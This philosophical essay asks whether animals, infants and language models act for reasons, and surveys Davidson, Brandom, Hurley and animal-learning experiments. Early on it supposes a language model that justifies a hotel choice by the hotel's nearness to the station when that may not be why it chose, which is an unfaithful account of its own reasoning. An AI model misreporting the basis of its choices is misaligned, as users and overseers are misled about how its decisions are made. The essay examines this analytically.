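# Acting for Reasons Without Language: Animals, Infants and Fluent Language Models

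## What it means to act for a reason

To act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that counts, or seems to count, in favor of doing it. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is coming acts for a reason, unlike someone who sneezes. The topic goes back to Plato and Aristotle. Hume and Kant disagreed about how far the faculty of reason can guide conduct, and in the past sixty years philosophers have turned from that faculty to the particular reasons that guide people or justify what they do. Their usual examples are adults who can say why they acted. Animals and infants, which lack language, and language models, which are fluent in it, are harder cases.

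A dog finds the front gate of a garden shut and goes round to the back. It seems to have gone round because the gate was shut, but it cannot give that reason. A language model is an AI system that has learned from a large body of text and answers requests in writing. Suppose a traveller gives one a list of hotels and asks it to choose. The model names a hotel and gives its nearness to the station as the reason, though the location may have had nothing to do with the choice. Whether the dog or the model acted for a reason depends on what we mean by "reason".

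### Three kinds of reason

*Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way in 2024) defines a *normative reason* as a fact that counts in favour of doing something. Such reasons can compete. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet, and what one ought to do depends on which reason defeats the other. Most philosophers hold that only facts can be normative reasons, because only what is true can count in favour of anything. If it will rain all Sunday, for example, the belief that Sunday will be sunny does not give anyone a normative reason to visit the Isle of Wight. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts, whether or not it is a good one. An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why something happened.

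A single fact can be a normative, a motivating and an explanatory reason. In *How many kinds of reasons?*, Maria Alvarez (2009) describes Jess, who is to have an operation the next day. When the nurse tells Jess to fast because of the operation, the nurse is giving her a normative reason. Jess fasts because of the operation, so it is also her motivating reason. When a friend suggests dinner and Jess mentions the operation, it explains why she is not eating. Alvarez concludes that the "kinds" of reason are roles a fact can play, and that nothing in the fact itself makes it a justifying or an explaining reason.

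The same consideration does not always play all of these roles. Suppose that the hospital has put off the operation for a week, but Jess has not opened the letter and fasts anyway. She no longer has a normative reason to go hungry tonight. She would still say her reason is that the operation is tomorrow, but since it isn't, that cannot explain her fasting. She fasts because she *believes* the operation is tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Shakespeare's Othello. Desdemona's supposed infidelity moves him to kill her, and his belief in it explains the killing, but she has been faithful.

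An explanatory reason need not be anyone's motive. Fred gives money to charity because he is generous, as Alvarez points out, but his generosity is not what he sees in favour of giving. Angie missed the party because she forgot about it, but forgetting was not her reason for staying at home. A rise in pressure can be the reason why there was an explosion, although explosions have no motives. There are, trivially, explanatory reasons why the dog went round to the back and why the model named that hotel. The dispute is over whether either of them had a motivating reason.

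To describe the hotel case, we also need the term *stated reason*, meaning the reason a speaker or a language model gives for a choice, whether or not it explains that choice. In honest adults who know their own minds, stated and motivating reasons are mostly the same, so they are easy to confuse.

### Doing what a reason favours, and acting for it

Imagine a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and this is a normative reason for it. But the minister, in a variant that Alvarez and Way consider in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is corrupt, and brings in the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She does exactly what the good reason favours. She acts in accordance with it, but not for it. (In parliament she will no doubt talk about the children.)

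The minister could care about the good reason and do what it favours, yet still not act for it. Donald Davidson makes the general point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without doing it for that reason. Suppose I hoover early, knowing both that I'll have no time later and that the noise will annoy a neighbour I dislike. I have both considerations in mind, but perhaps only one of them gets me out of bed. Davidson thought that only a causal reading could explain what it means to say that I hoovered "because" of that one. Even if we reject the causal reading, it suggests a useful test for both creatures and machines, which is to ask whether an action was done because of a reason or merely fits it.

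A more demanding condition is *responding to a reason as a reason*, which means acting on a fact because one takes it to count in favour of the action. According to Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, the agent must grasp the fact as favouring the action, and must act, or try to, because of that grasp. Their example of a normative reason, a burning building, can be extended to three cases. Someone who goes out for a cigarette, unaware of the fire, does what the fire favours by luck. Someone who smells smoke and runs out is at least moved by the fire. Someone who takes the fire to count in favour of leaving, and leaves because of this, responds to it as a reason. This need not involve inner speech. Niederl and Virányi accept that hardly any adult explicitly applies a concept like "favouring" when acting. On their account, it is enough that the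 facts attract the agent, in a competent way, to what they favour.

It is also not always clear what "as a reason" should cover. The philosopher Julia Markovits describes someone who runs into a burning house to save a trapped child, hoping for praise and a reward. The rescuer acts on the fact that the child is inside. That fact is a moral reason because of the child's life, but the rescuer doesn't care about the child's life and so doesn't respond to the fact as a moral reason. Some philosophers think the rescuer lacks the right desire, while others think the rescuer lacks a kind of knowledge about which facts favour which actions. This disagreement matters for animals, because having the right sort of desire seems to demand less of a dog than knowing about reasons.

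Ordinary human action may meet the demanding condition less often than one would suppose. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes people who see the last bus about to leave, start running, and miss it by a wide margin. They could have been running to reach the door in time, or to get the driver to see them and wait, but they may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing the bus. Their running was purposive and there were good reasons for it, but they were not aware of those reasons as reasons. Butterfill argues that such actions differ in kind from actions that the agent performs partly because they seem reasonable, and places infants, dogs and rats on the unreflective side, as "responsive to reasons, but never knowingly". Butterfill applies the phrase "acting for reasons" only to the reflective kind, and so uses it more strictly than many philosophers do.

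Others would place animals between inanimate things and people who act for reasons. When a house collapses, there is a reason why it collapsed, but that is not the house's reason for collapsing. When a person opens a drawer, the reason may well be that person's reason for opening it. In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Marcus considers a cat that paws open a cupboard because it knows where the treats are, and holds that this explanation cites more than a mere reason why but less than a full reason for. Susan Hurley and Hans-Johann Glock would give the cat more than that, while Alvarez and Christine Korsgaard deny that animals respond to reasons as reasons.

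### What a motivating reason is

Suppose the dog does act for a reason. On one view, the reason is something in the dog's mind, and on another, it is something about the gate.

Davidson gave the classic version of the psychological answer. Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants, urges, moral views, lifelong tastes and passing whims. Davidson called the attitude and belief together the *primary reason* and argued that it causes the action. The belief has to be about the action under a particular description. In Davidson's example, I flip a switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and, without knowing it, alert a prowler. I have done one thing, which has four descriptions. My wanting to turn on the light gives my reason for flipping the switch, but I had no reason for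 alerting the prowler.

We can easily attribute such a pair to the dog by saying that it wants to get into the garden and believes that the way round the back is open. This doesn't settle whether anything in the dog corresponds to those words. Davidson himself came to deny that creatures without language have beliefs. Talk of descriptions also seems awkward for an animal that can't describe anything, though this didn't trouble Elizabeth Anscombe, who did as much as anyone to make descriptions central to the theory of action. On her view, as Marcus reports it, a cat stalking a bird has an intention but cannot express it.

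The rival answer starts from what people think about when they decide what to do. Othello, in his jealousy, broods on what he thinks Desdemona has done, not on whether he believes it. Jonathan Dancy argued that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be a good reason for the action, or else nobody could ever act for a good reason. The operation, rather than Jess's belief in it, counts in favour of fasting. If the belief were her motivating reason, she could not be fasting for the reason that makes fasting sensible, and this seems plainly wrong. Someone who goes to the doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him may well be acting on a fact about his own mind, but people usually act on facts about the world, or what they take to be facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that motivating reasons are mental states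 was once dominant but is now held by a minority.

The fact view has difficulty with error. If the operation is not tomorrow, there is no fact for Jess to act on. Alvarez replies that in such cases the agent acts on a merely *apparent* reason, which the agent wrongly treats as a reason. In a paper in *Synthese*, Alvarez also rejects the compromise on which some reasons are facts and others are false beliefs. Dancy prefers to say that the reason is what Jess believes, even though it is false, and not her believing it. This sounds odd, since it is hard to say that her reason was that the operation was tomorrow and also that it wasn't tomorrow. Part of this dispute is verbal. The rest is about whether a reason is essentially something that can explain and justify, in which case it had better be true, or something that can serve as a premise in reasoning, in which case it need not be.

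Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must know a fact in order to act on it. Suppose a person glances at a stopped clock that shows five and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be five. John Hyman and others would say that the person was lucky rather than guided by the fact, because acting on a fact requires knowing it. This proposed requirement is relevant to animals, since a dog that has just seen a shut gate might be thought to know that it is shut.

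What we have to show about the dog depends on which view we take. For Davidson, we must first establish that it has beliefs and wants. On the fact view, the reason is a fact about what is at the gate, and the dog must be able to be aware of that fact and be guided by it. Glock uses this view to argue that animals can act for reasons. But the fact view doesn't settle the question in animals' favour, since Alvarez holds it and is still a sceptic.

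### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers set these weights. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given all those before it. After "To be or not to", it should rate "be" highly. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the weights over trillions of words of text until the predictions are good. The network can then write by adding one token after another, and it continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample requests and responses, and on people's rankings of its answers. Human writing is full of people explaining themselves, so a model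 trained on it can, unsurprisingly, supply a reason for almost anything, including its own choices. The most advanced models also learn to write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer, and with access to tools they can carry out long tasks in many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then relates an AI agent's success to that length. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Newer models have since gone further.

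Arguing that a language model only predicts tokens, and therefore has no reasons, does not settle the hotel case. Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy. It overlooks posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that dogs have no reasons because natural selection favours only reproduction. Fluency doesn't show that the model has reasons either, since it could write "because it is near the station" whether or not the station affected its pick. To find out, one has to look at how the pick came about, as one would with the dog.

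The two cases raise two questions about motivating reasons. One is whether a creature can act for reasons without being able to give them, and the other is whether a system can give reasons for what it does without acting for any.

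## Arguments that reasons require language

Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom both hold that a creature without language cannot act for reasons. Davidson argues from what it takes to have a belief, and Brandom from what it takes to make a claim. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, calls the view that animals without language have no thoughts *lingualism*. He later widened the term to cover the view that such animals lack only the higher capacities that action requires.

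### Davidson's premises

Davidson made his case in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again, more fully, in "Rational Animals" (1982). To be a rational animal, according to Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, is just to have *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. The attitudes can be as confused or absurd as you like. Davidson declined to rule on whether dolphins, apes or politicians qualify, since he wanted to know what makes anything rational. Applied to acting for reasons, his argument has four premises:

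1. Whoever acts for a reason has beliefs.
2. A belief has its content only within a network of other beliefs.
3. Whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be false.
4. Only a creature that communicates with others in language has the concept of belief.

It follows that only creatures with language act for reasons. This conclusion would follow even without the claim about networks. Davidson uses the network to show how much it takes to have even one belief, and then argues that a creature with so many beliefs is bound to be surprised sometimes. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), sets out a similar argument about belief, grants that it is valid, and argues against its premises.

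The claim that acting for a reason requires belief comes from Davidson's theory of action, in which a reason pairs a belief with a want. Someone who thinks reasons are facts can object that a dog's reason for going round to the back is that the gate is shut, not anything in its head. Davidson's best answer is that nobody can act on a fact without being aware of it. If you step on my toes, that neither explains nor justifies my stepping on yours unless I believe you did it. Keil quotes this example against Glock in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, and adds that reasons are answers to why-questions, which animals neither ask nor answer. Still, being aware of a fact may require less than Davidson demands of a belief. If so, a dog could act for a reason even if Davidson is right about everything else.

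### The dog at the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and a student of Wittgenstein, told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing a cat from next door. The cat makes for an oak, but just before reaching it turns aside and climbs a maple instead. The dog misses the turn, so it stands up against the oak, scratching at the trunk and barking at the leaves overhead. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would very probably be right to say so.

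Suppose a dog seems to believe that a cat climbed an oak, which happens to be the oldest tree in view. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in view, or that it climbed the same tree as last time. He thought this counted against the dog's having a belief at all. When we report a person's belief, the description we use matters. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Philosophers call such contexts *opaque*, because swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make a true report of someone's belief false. If nothing about the dog could settle which description is right, perhaps we are not reporting a belief.

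Davidson argued that the difficulty remains even if we say only that the dog believes, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the oak. The dog must still be able to pick the oak out somehow. It might think of it as a tree, but then it would need many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow in soil, put out leaves and can catch fire. Davidson allowed that there is no fixed list of such beliefs, but he argued that without many of them, nothing would make the dog's belief a belief about a tree. The same goes for the cat. Whichever belief we start with, we soon reach others that we have no idea how to test for in a dog, and without those the first seems doubtful too.

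This argument is partly right, but it doesn't show that beliefs require language. Roskies points out that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite, opaque contents, it doesn't follow that a creature needs sentences to have beliefs. That would follow only if nothing except language could supply such contents, and Davidson never shows this. Even if thought did need a medium like language, that medium might be internal. Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in a "language of thought" that a creature can have without speaking or understanding any public language.

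A similar objection applies to the list of beliefs about trees. If no particular belief is required, it is hard to see why the dog's list must fail. The dog has no beliefs about soil, but it may well expect trees to stay where they are, cats to climb them, and cats that have climbed them to be somewhere overhead. These expectations form a small network. Glock concludes that we can learn a good deal from the arguments from description and from networks about how far thought depends on language, but that they leave room for animals to have simple thoughts. He concedes to Davidson that when we say the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, our words have connections with other words that go well beyond anything in the dog's behaviour, so the report fits the dog awkwardly. On this view, the awkwardness comes from our vocabulary, and the dog may still have a thought.

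Davidson also asked what it takes to have a concept, such as the concept of a cat. One reply that Glock takes up treats concepts as abilities to discriminate, so a dog that tells cats from squirrels and treats them differently would have a concept of a cat, even if it is not quite ours. Davidson answered that this test is too easy to pass, since mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. To have the concept, he held, one must be able to make sense of *misapplying* it, that is, of judging that something is a cat when it isn't. A mouse that runs from a stuffed cat has made a mistake by our standards, but this doesn't show that the mouse could ever regard it as a mistake.

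The answer moves the dispute from how many beliefs a creature has to whether it can recognise error, which seems a lot to require for having a simple concept. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, take concepts to be the building blocks of thoughts, which animals usually acquire through experience and development, and deny that having them depends on human language. An animal's concepts may not match our words for them, but they think careful experiments can bring the two closer together. If that is right, the question about the oldest tree in sight is partly empirical. Researchers could test whether the dog returns to the same oak after a storm has stripped it, or whether any tall trunk will do. The results would not show that the dog thinks in sentences, but they would narrow down what it was tracking.

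### Explaining a dog and explaining a missile

The plainest evidence against Davidson is that ascribing beliefs to animals works. We explain what dogs do, and sometimes predict it, by saying what they want and think, and we usually have no better explanation. Davidson accepted this, but compared it to the case of an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles. The observer might find no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed that moving as it did would achieve this. The observer would be justified but wrong, because the desire and the belief belonged to the people who designed the missile.

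Fellows takes the same side in *Animal Belief*, with a more everyday example. Fido rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. The best explanation may be that he believed there was a bone there, but Fellows holds that the usefulness of this explanation does not show that Fido literally believed anything.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because we stop attributing beliefs to the missile only when we have a better explanation that refers to its engineers, and the dog has no engineers. Davidson noted that many animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles do, and that we often have no other way to explain their behaviour. He therefore needed to show that explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs claims more, in some respect, than the behaviour can support.

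This position is also odd for Davidson because he was an *interpretationist*. He held, roughly, that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of what it does, so he has less right than most to say that the best interpretation of the dog succeeds but is false. Roskies presses this point, and observes that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who happened to be silent. Davidson could answer that the silent person is able to speak, and that this ability shows in a much richer pattern of possible behaviour. But he would then have to explain why speech, rather than some other behaviour, should decide whether a creature has beliefs.

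### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson acknowledged that the trouble over descriptions and networks suggests only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". To show that there can't be any, he argued that every believer must have the concept of belief and that only language can provide it.

In Davidson's example, I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. I might simply lose the belief and carry on. If I am surprised, according to Davidson, I become aware of a contrast between what I believed and what I now believe, and so come to think that the earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which nobody can have without the concept of belief. (Being startled is different, and requires no beliefs.) Davidson meant that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs needed for having any without being liable to surprises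 of this kind, not that thinkers always reflect on their thoughts.

Malcolm held that a dog can think without language but cannot have thoughts without it. In his terms, a dog *thinks* that the cat is up the oak if it is aware of this, but *has the thought* only if it is aware of being aware of it. Davidson agreed that having the thought requires language, but denied that a creature could think that the cat is up the oak without being capable of having the thought.

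Another philosopher, Donald Weiss, tried to describe reflection without speech. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, has never met another creature and has no language. Through one-way mirrors, we see him heat a piece of shiny metal and try to hammer it out, but it won't bend. He tries again, more slowly, and fails. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes with his eyes fixed ahead, then leaps up, piles wood on the fire, reheats the metal and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complained that the description begs the question, but agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. So Davidson must deny that Arthur is surprised, which is hard to do given how Arthur behaves.

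The natural objection is that surprise requires only that a creature represent the world as being one way, find it another way, and react to the mismatch. It need not also think, "I had a belief, and it was false." Developmental psychologists rely on this when they test infants who cannot yet talk, because infants look longer at events that do not fit what they expect. In Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-olds watched a hand add a second doll to one already behind a screen, and looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two. Roskies takes such findings to show that the capacity for surprise does not depend on language, and concludes that Davidson's own test counts against his view.

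Davidson's best answer is that long looking is not surprise in his sense. The infant attends to what violates its expectation, but its looking doesn't show that it compares its old belief with a new one. I think this is a fair reply about the infants, but it weakens the argument, which is persuasive only while "surprise" covers both a reaction to a mismatch and a judgement about one's own past belief. Surprise was supposed to be something that every believer plainly has. Every believer may well have the reaction, but so do infants who can't speak. The judgement may need language, but it is no longer obvious that every believer can make it.

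Roskies sees the same problem with the phrase "the concept of belief". Psychologists often credit children with this concept when they pass a false-belief test, for instance by predicting that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place. On the traditional account, children pass at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. So if these tests measure the concept, one can have beliefs without it. Some later experiments, beginning with one by Onishi and Baillargeon in 2005, suggest that infants track other people's false beliefs well before they can speak. If so, one can have the concept without language. Either conclusion would contradict one of Davidson's premises, although Roskies allows that the infants may be tracking something simpler than belief.

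Davidson probably meant something more modest: the idea that how things are can differ from how one takes them to be. Having this idea is a more plausible condition on believing, but it is less plausible that only speakers could have it. To support that claim, he appealed to our interactions with other people.

### Triangulation

Davidson thought that our sense of an objective world comes from a kind of triangulation between two creatures. He compared it to the way a person who can move locates an object by taking bearings from two places and finding where the lines cross. A person fixed to one spot could tell the object's direction but not its distance. In Davidson's version, two creatures take the place of the two viewpoints, and each reacts to the object and to the other's reactions. Language connects the creatures, as the base line connects the two places in ordinary triangulation.

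Davidson used the triangle for two purposes. The first was to explain what determines what a thought is about. When a dog salivates at the ringing of a bell, we say that it is responding to the bell, but it would salivate in the same way if someone made the air near its ears vibrate in the right pattern, or stimulated the right nerves. In Davidson's view, we pick the bell because we find the ringings alike and also find the dog's salivations alike, and the bell is where the dog's line to the world crosses our line to it. The same holds for a child who learns to say "table". If a creature were alone, he argued, there would be no fact about whether it was responding to a table or to something at the surface of its skin.

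Davidson also used the triangle to explain how error is possible. Once two creatures have learned to match their reactions, each can expect something in the world when it sees the other react. If one screams and there is no lion, that expectation fails, and there is now a difference between reacting and reacting correctly. But Davidson did not think such a triangle is enough for thought. Fish in a school react to one another's movements. Certain monkeys give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and the monkeys that hear them climb, run or hide accordingly. He denied that even the monkeys' behavior shows belief or language. He thought the two creatures must also be able to tell each other *that* something is so, and know that they share a world about which either might be wrong.

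Roskies objects that triangulation doesn't seem to need speech, since pointing, playing or working together on the same thing would be enough. Roskies also argues that before another creature can help me discover a world outside my mind, I must already take that creature to be part of such a world. Otherwise it is only one more part of how things appear to me. So triangulation may sharpen a sense of objectivity but cannot be its source.

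Couto (2022) considers the report that young vervet monkeys give alarm calls for the wrong things and that adults then correct them. This looks like a practice that has standards without language. Davidson's reply is that correcting behaviour changes it but does not teach the learner that it was incorrect. Toilet training a child or a dog, he said, "is like fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow".

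That is a good reply, but it applies to human children as well. Adults correct a child's first words, and if correction only adjusts dispositions, it is unclear how the child ever gets further. Davidson accepted that infants start out uttering words without understanding them, just as a mouse with the right vocal cords could be trained to say "cheese". He thought we lack a vocabulary for describing a half-formed mind.

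Keil does not regard this as a special problem for lingualism. Nobody can name the day on which a child first deliberated, just as nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, yet some men are plainly bald. This defends the claim that infants and adults differ greatly, but it does not show that language makes the difference.

Davidson argued that communication in language is enough for the idea of objective truth, since people who disagree must be considering the same claim. He also had to show that there is no other way to get that idea, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else one could get it, and he offered an analogy with taking bearings in place of an argument.

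### Denial or doubt

For this reason Couto proposes a gentler reading, on which Davidson meant that we can never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home is useful, and justified to that extent. But if Fido's owner is the President of the United States, Fido's behaviour fits "the President is home" just as well, and without speech we can't tell which of these or countless other sets of beliefs he has.

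Couto's reading is hard to sustain as an account of what Davidson thought. He gave at least ten talks under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". He later called the title tendentious, but in the same note he said he had argued that only creatures with a language can think. In a later essay he wrote that dogs do not have beliefs or any other propositional attitudes. Couto's reading is much better as an account of what Davidson's arguments support, because an argument with an admitted gap at its last step can leave us unsure whether the dog has a belief but can't show that it has none.

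Keil suggests that a lingualist need not claim to know in advance that animals lack thought. The lingualist can instead put the burden of proof on the other side by appealing to Morgan's canon, the rule in psychology that one should not explain behaviour by a higher capacity where a lower one will do. On this view, behaviour alone never quite establishes the higher capacity. Melis and Monsó report that comparative psychologists, by contrast, assume that animals have beliefs rather than testing whether they do, and study further questions, such as whether an ape can tell what another ape believes. This assumption is not proof, but it has guided so much research that it deserves more credit than the missile example allows.

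### Brandom's parrot

Brandom's argument in *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts from what people do to one another when they talk. It does not depend on Davidson's claims about surprise, although Melis and Monsó list both men among the sceptics about animal belief.

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a woman beside the cage who says "red" at the same things. According to Brandom, she has made a claim and the parrot has only made a noise. For him, the difference lies in the commitments she takes on by saying the word, rather than in any feeling of understanding that accompanies it.

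On Brandom's account, to assert something is to undertake a *commitment*. When the woman says that the ball is red, she commits herself to its being coloured, whether or not she thinks of this, and she can't consistently say that it is green all over. If a bystander remarks that the lamp has a red bulb, she should justify her claim or take it back. In the meantime, others may rely on her word, repeat it, and refer anyone who doubts it to her. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons. The players keep score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are *entitled* to it. A player can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when a man announces that it will rain tomorrow because he dreamt it.

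The parrot does none of this. It does not infer "red" from "scarlet" or "coloured" from "red", or treat "red" as ruling out "green". Brandom compares such responses to those of a piece of iron, which rusts reliably in damp air without classifying the air as damp. He thinks a word gets its content from its place in a web of inferences, and that it enters that web only when someone uses it in claims for which they can be held responsible.

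Brandom extends this account to action. Someone who reasons "only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it" ends with a commitment to do something, and others can ask for reasons for it, just as they can for a claim. The person need not run through the reasoning or tell anybody about it, but they must be able to undertake commitments and answer for them. On Brandom's view, the dog at the garden gate does not act for a reason, because acting for a reason means acting on something that can serve as a premise. Only what someone could claim can serve as a premise, and only participants in the game of giving and asking for reasons can claim anything.

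The argument's weak point is its step from inference to a need for other people. Even if a reason must support some things and exclude others, it is not clear why a creature would need company to have one. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that arrives at a waterhole, sees no predators and takes it to be safe to drink. Then the bushes rustle, and it takes the place to be unsafe and runs. The gazelle drops its first view because the second excludes it, and nobody has to hold the gazelle responsible for this to happen.

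Brandom's best answer resembles Davidson's point about the bathtub. The gazelle is disposed to stop drinking when it hears a rustle. That disposition fits the rule that a place cannot be both safe and unsafe, but this doesn't show that the gazelle is bound by the rule. If it kept drinking and a lion caught it, its behaviour would have been different, but nothing in the gazelle would make that a *mistake in reasoning* rather than bad luck. Commitments supply the missing standard, because a speaker is bound by what follows from a claim even when disposed to ignore it. The answer has some force, but it assumes that standards come from social life. Someone who thinks the world already makes a belief correct or incorrect will see no need for another source of standards.

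Brandom's view also raises a problem about origins. If claims get their content from a practice, creatures that could not yet make claims must have started that practice. He accepts this, and describes how a group without language might already treat some conduct as improper, for example by beating anyone who enters a certain hut without the right kind of leaf. Some sense of correct and incorrect conduct therefore comes before speech, but he maintains that it does not yet give anyone reasons, because a blow with a stick is not a claim and cannot serve as a premise. His position is consistent, but it implies that creatures can begin to be answerable to one another without language.

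### What speech alone leaves out

Neither philosopher thinks that producing the right words is enough, so the mouse that says "cheese" and the parrot that says "red" fail by both their standards. The two philosophers disagree about what else the animals would need.

Davidson held that to have thoughts, a creature must be an interpreter: it must understand what others say and take them to be talking about a world it shares with them. Its words must be tied to things in that world through a history in which it and others reacted to the same objects. It needs wants as well as beliefs, because a creature's beliefs show in what it does. Davidson also expected its language to have some structure. He thought a language of only names and simple labels would hardly count as a language, and he saw clear evidence of thought only where speakers can use words like "some" and "all". But he did not think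 speakers must share a vocabulary or conventions. If the only two speakers in the world were one who spoke only Sherpa and one who spoke only English, they could still come to understand each other.

Brandom requires a reasoner to be someone whom others can hold to a claim and who can hold others to theirs. A man who tells his neighbour that the ice is safe, knowing that it isn't, has committed himself to its being safe and is answerable if the neighbour falls in. For Brandom he has made the claim in full, whereas Davidson, looking for the belief that explains the lie, will find that the man believes the ice is unsafe. An actor who speaks the same line on stage commits himself to nothing, however well he understands it. Because a speaker can undertake a commitment without the belief that usually goes with it, whether a language model undertakes commitments when it makes assertions is a separate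 question from whether it has beliefs.

What the arguments show depends on which premise is rejected. Davidson relied most on the claim that believers need the concept of belief, which Glock considers the least convincing part of the case. If we reject that claim, the points about descriptions and networks still make it very doubtful that a dog could think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or expect its owner back a week on Tuesday. But they do not rule out the dog thinking, in whatever rough way a dog can, that the cat is up there, and barking for that reason. If we instead keep the claim about the concept of belief and reject the one about communication, a dog must have some grasp of its own mistakes before it can believe anything, and experiments could help to show whether any dog does.

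The premise to drop from Brandom's argument is that reasons can have a place in a web of inferences only through claims that people make to one another. Without it, he still has a good account of assertion and of why the parrot asserts nothing. The dog at the gate owes nobody an explanation, but it could still have gone round to the back because the gate was shut, provided that it can treat one thing as settling or excluding another. We can't learn from a theory of assertion how much of this a dog can do.

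## Hurley's case for reasons bound to particular contexts

Susan Hurley thought Davidson and Brandom were wrong to start from belief and assertion and reach action later. In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), she argued that animals can have reasons for what they do without being able to reason about things in general. *Making sense of animals* (2006) merges that paper with her replies to two critics. Hurley pictured an animal's reasons as islands. What the animal does in one context can make sense given what it wants and perceives, even though it may be unable to solve a problem of the same logical form in another.

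### Two conditions

Hurley denies that acting for a reason takes *conceptual ability*, by which she means the ability to take a thought apart and recombine its elements in any context. Someone with this ability who can think that the gate is shut and that the shop is open can also think that the shop is shut, and can reason about shops as well as gates. She is willing to suppose that reasons for belief require this ability, but she thinks nothing follows about reasons for action, because a reason to do something is not a reason to believe that one should do it. If it were, it would be hard to see how genuine reasons could conflict. There are real reasons both to tell and not to tell the funny but embarrassing joke, but "I should tell it" and "I shouldn't tell it" can't both be true.

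Hurley suspects that philosophers who say agents need concepts have used "having reasons" in two senses. In the thin sense, a creature has a reason if something makes its action appropriate from its own perspective. In the rich sense, it must also be able to use the reason as a premise in inferences about many different subjects. An agent must have reasons in the thin sense. Having reasons in the rich sense requires concepts, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs them.

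Hurley sets two conditions for the thin sense. The agent must have *means-end flexibility*, the ability to pursue one goal by different means and to use one means for different goals, and it must be able to make mistakes. Both ideas are familiar from Davidson and Daniel Dennett, but she drops Davidson's demand that the agent also have concepts and interpret other minds. The reason must still cause the action in the right way, which is as hard to spell out for people as for dogs. She does not require the agent to be conscious of the reason, since people who deceive themselves act on reasons that are their own but that they are unaware of.

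### What a rat's lever press depends on

The evidence for the first condition comes mostly from rats. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson restate their 1990 criterion for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. Experiments must show that the action depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result, and that the two interact rationally. This suggests two tests. In an *omission test*, the usual response now prevents the reward, and the experimenter checks whether the animal stops responding. In a *devaluation test*, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive and checks whether the animal still works for it. Psychologists have since adapted the devaluation test for small children, and one could also adapt it for a language model.

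Much behaviour that looks purposeful fails the omission test. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, taught forty hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup, then put them one at a time in a runway where the cup moved whenever they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction and twice as far, so they drove it away by running towards it and could have reached it by walking away. Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. These chicks reached the food on only 22% of trials when the visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35% when the cup moved alone. The other chicks, whose cup moved half as far as they did, succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials respectively. When Hershberger switched the machinery off at the end, all the groups reached the cup on nearly every trial.

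Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who favour a more evolutionary approach to animal minds, objected that these chicks may have reasonably believed that approaching works, since getting food on about a third of trials might be enough to convince them. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. Then each peck began to cancel the food. Because food no longer followed the signal, the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two such cycles in forty trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it should not have started again just after *not* pecking had brought food.

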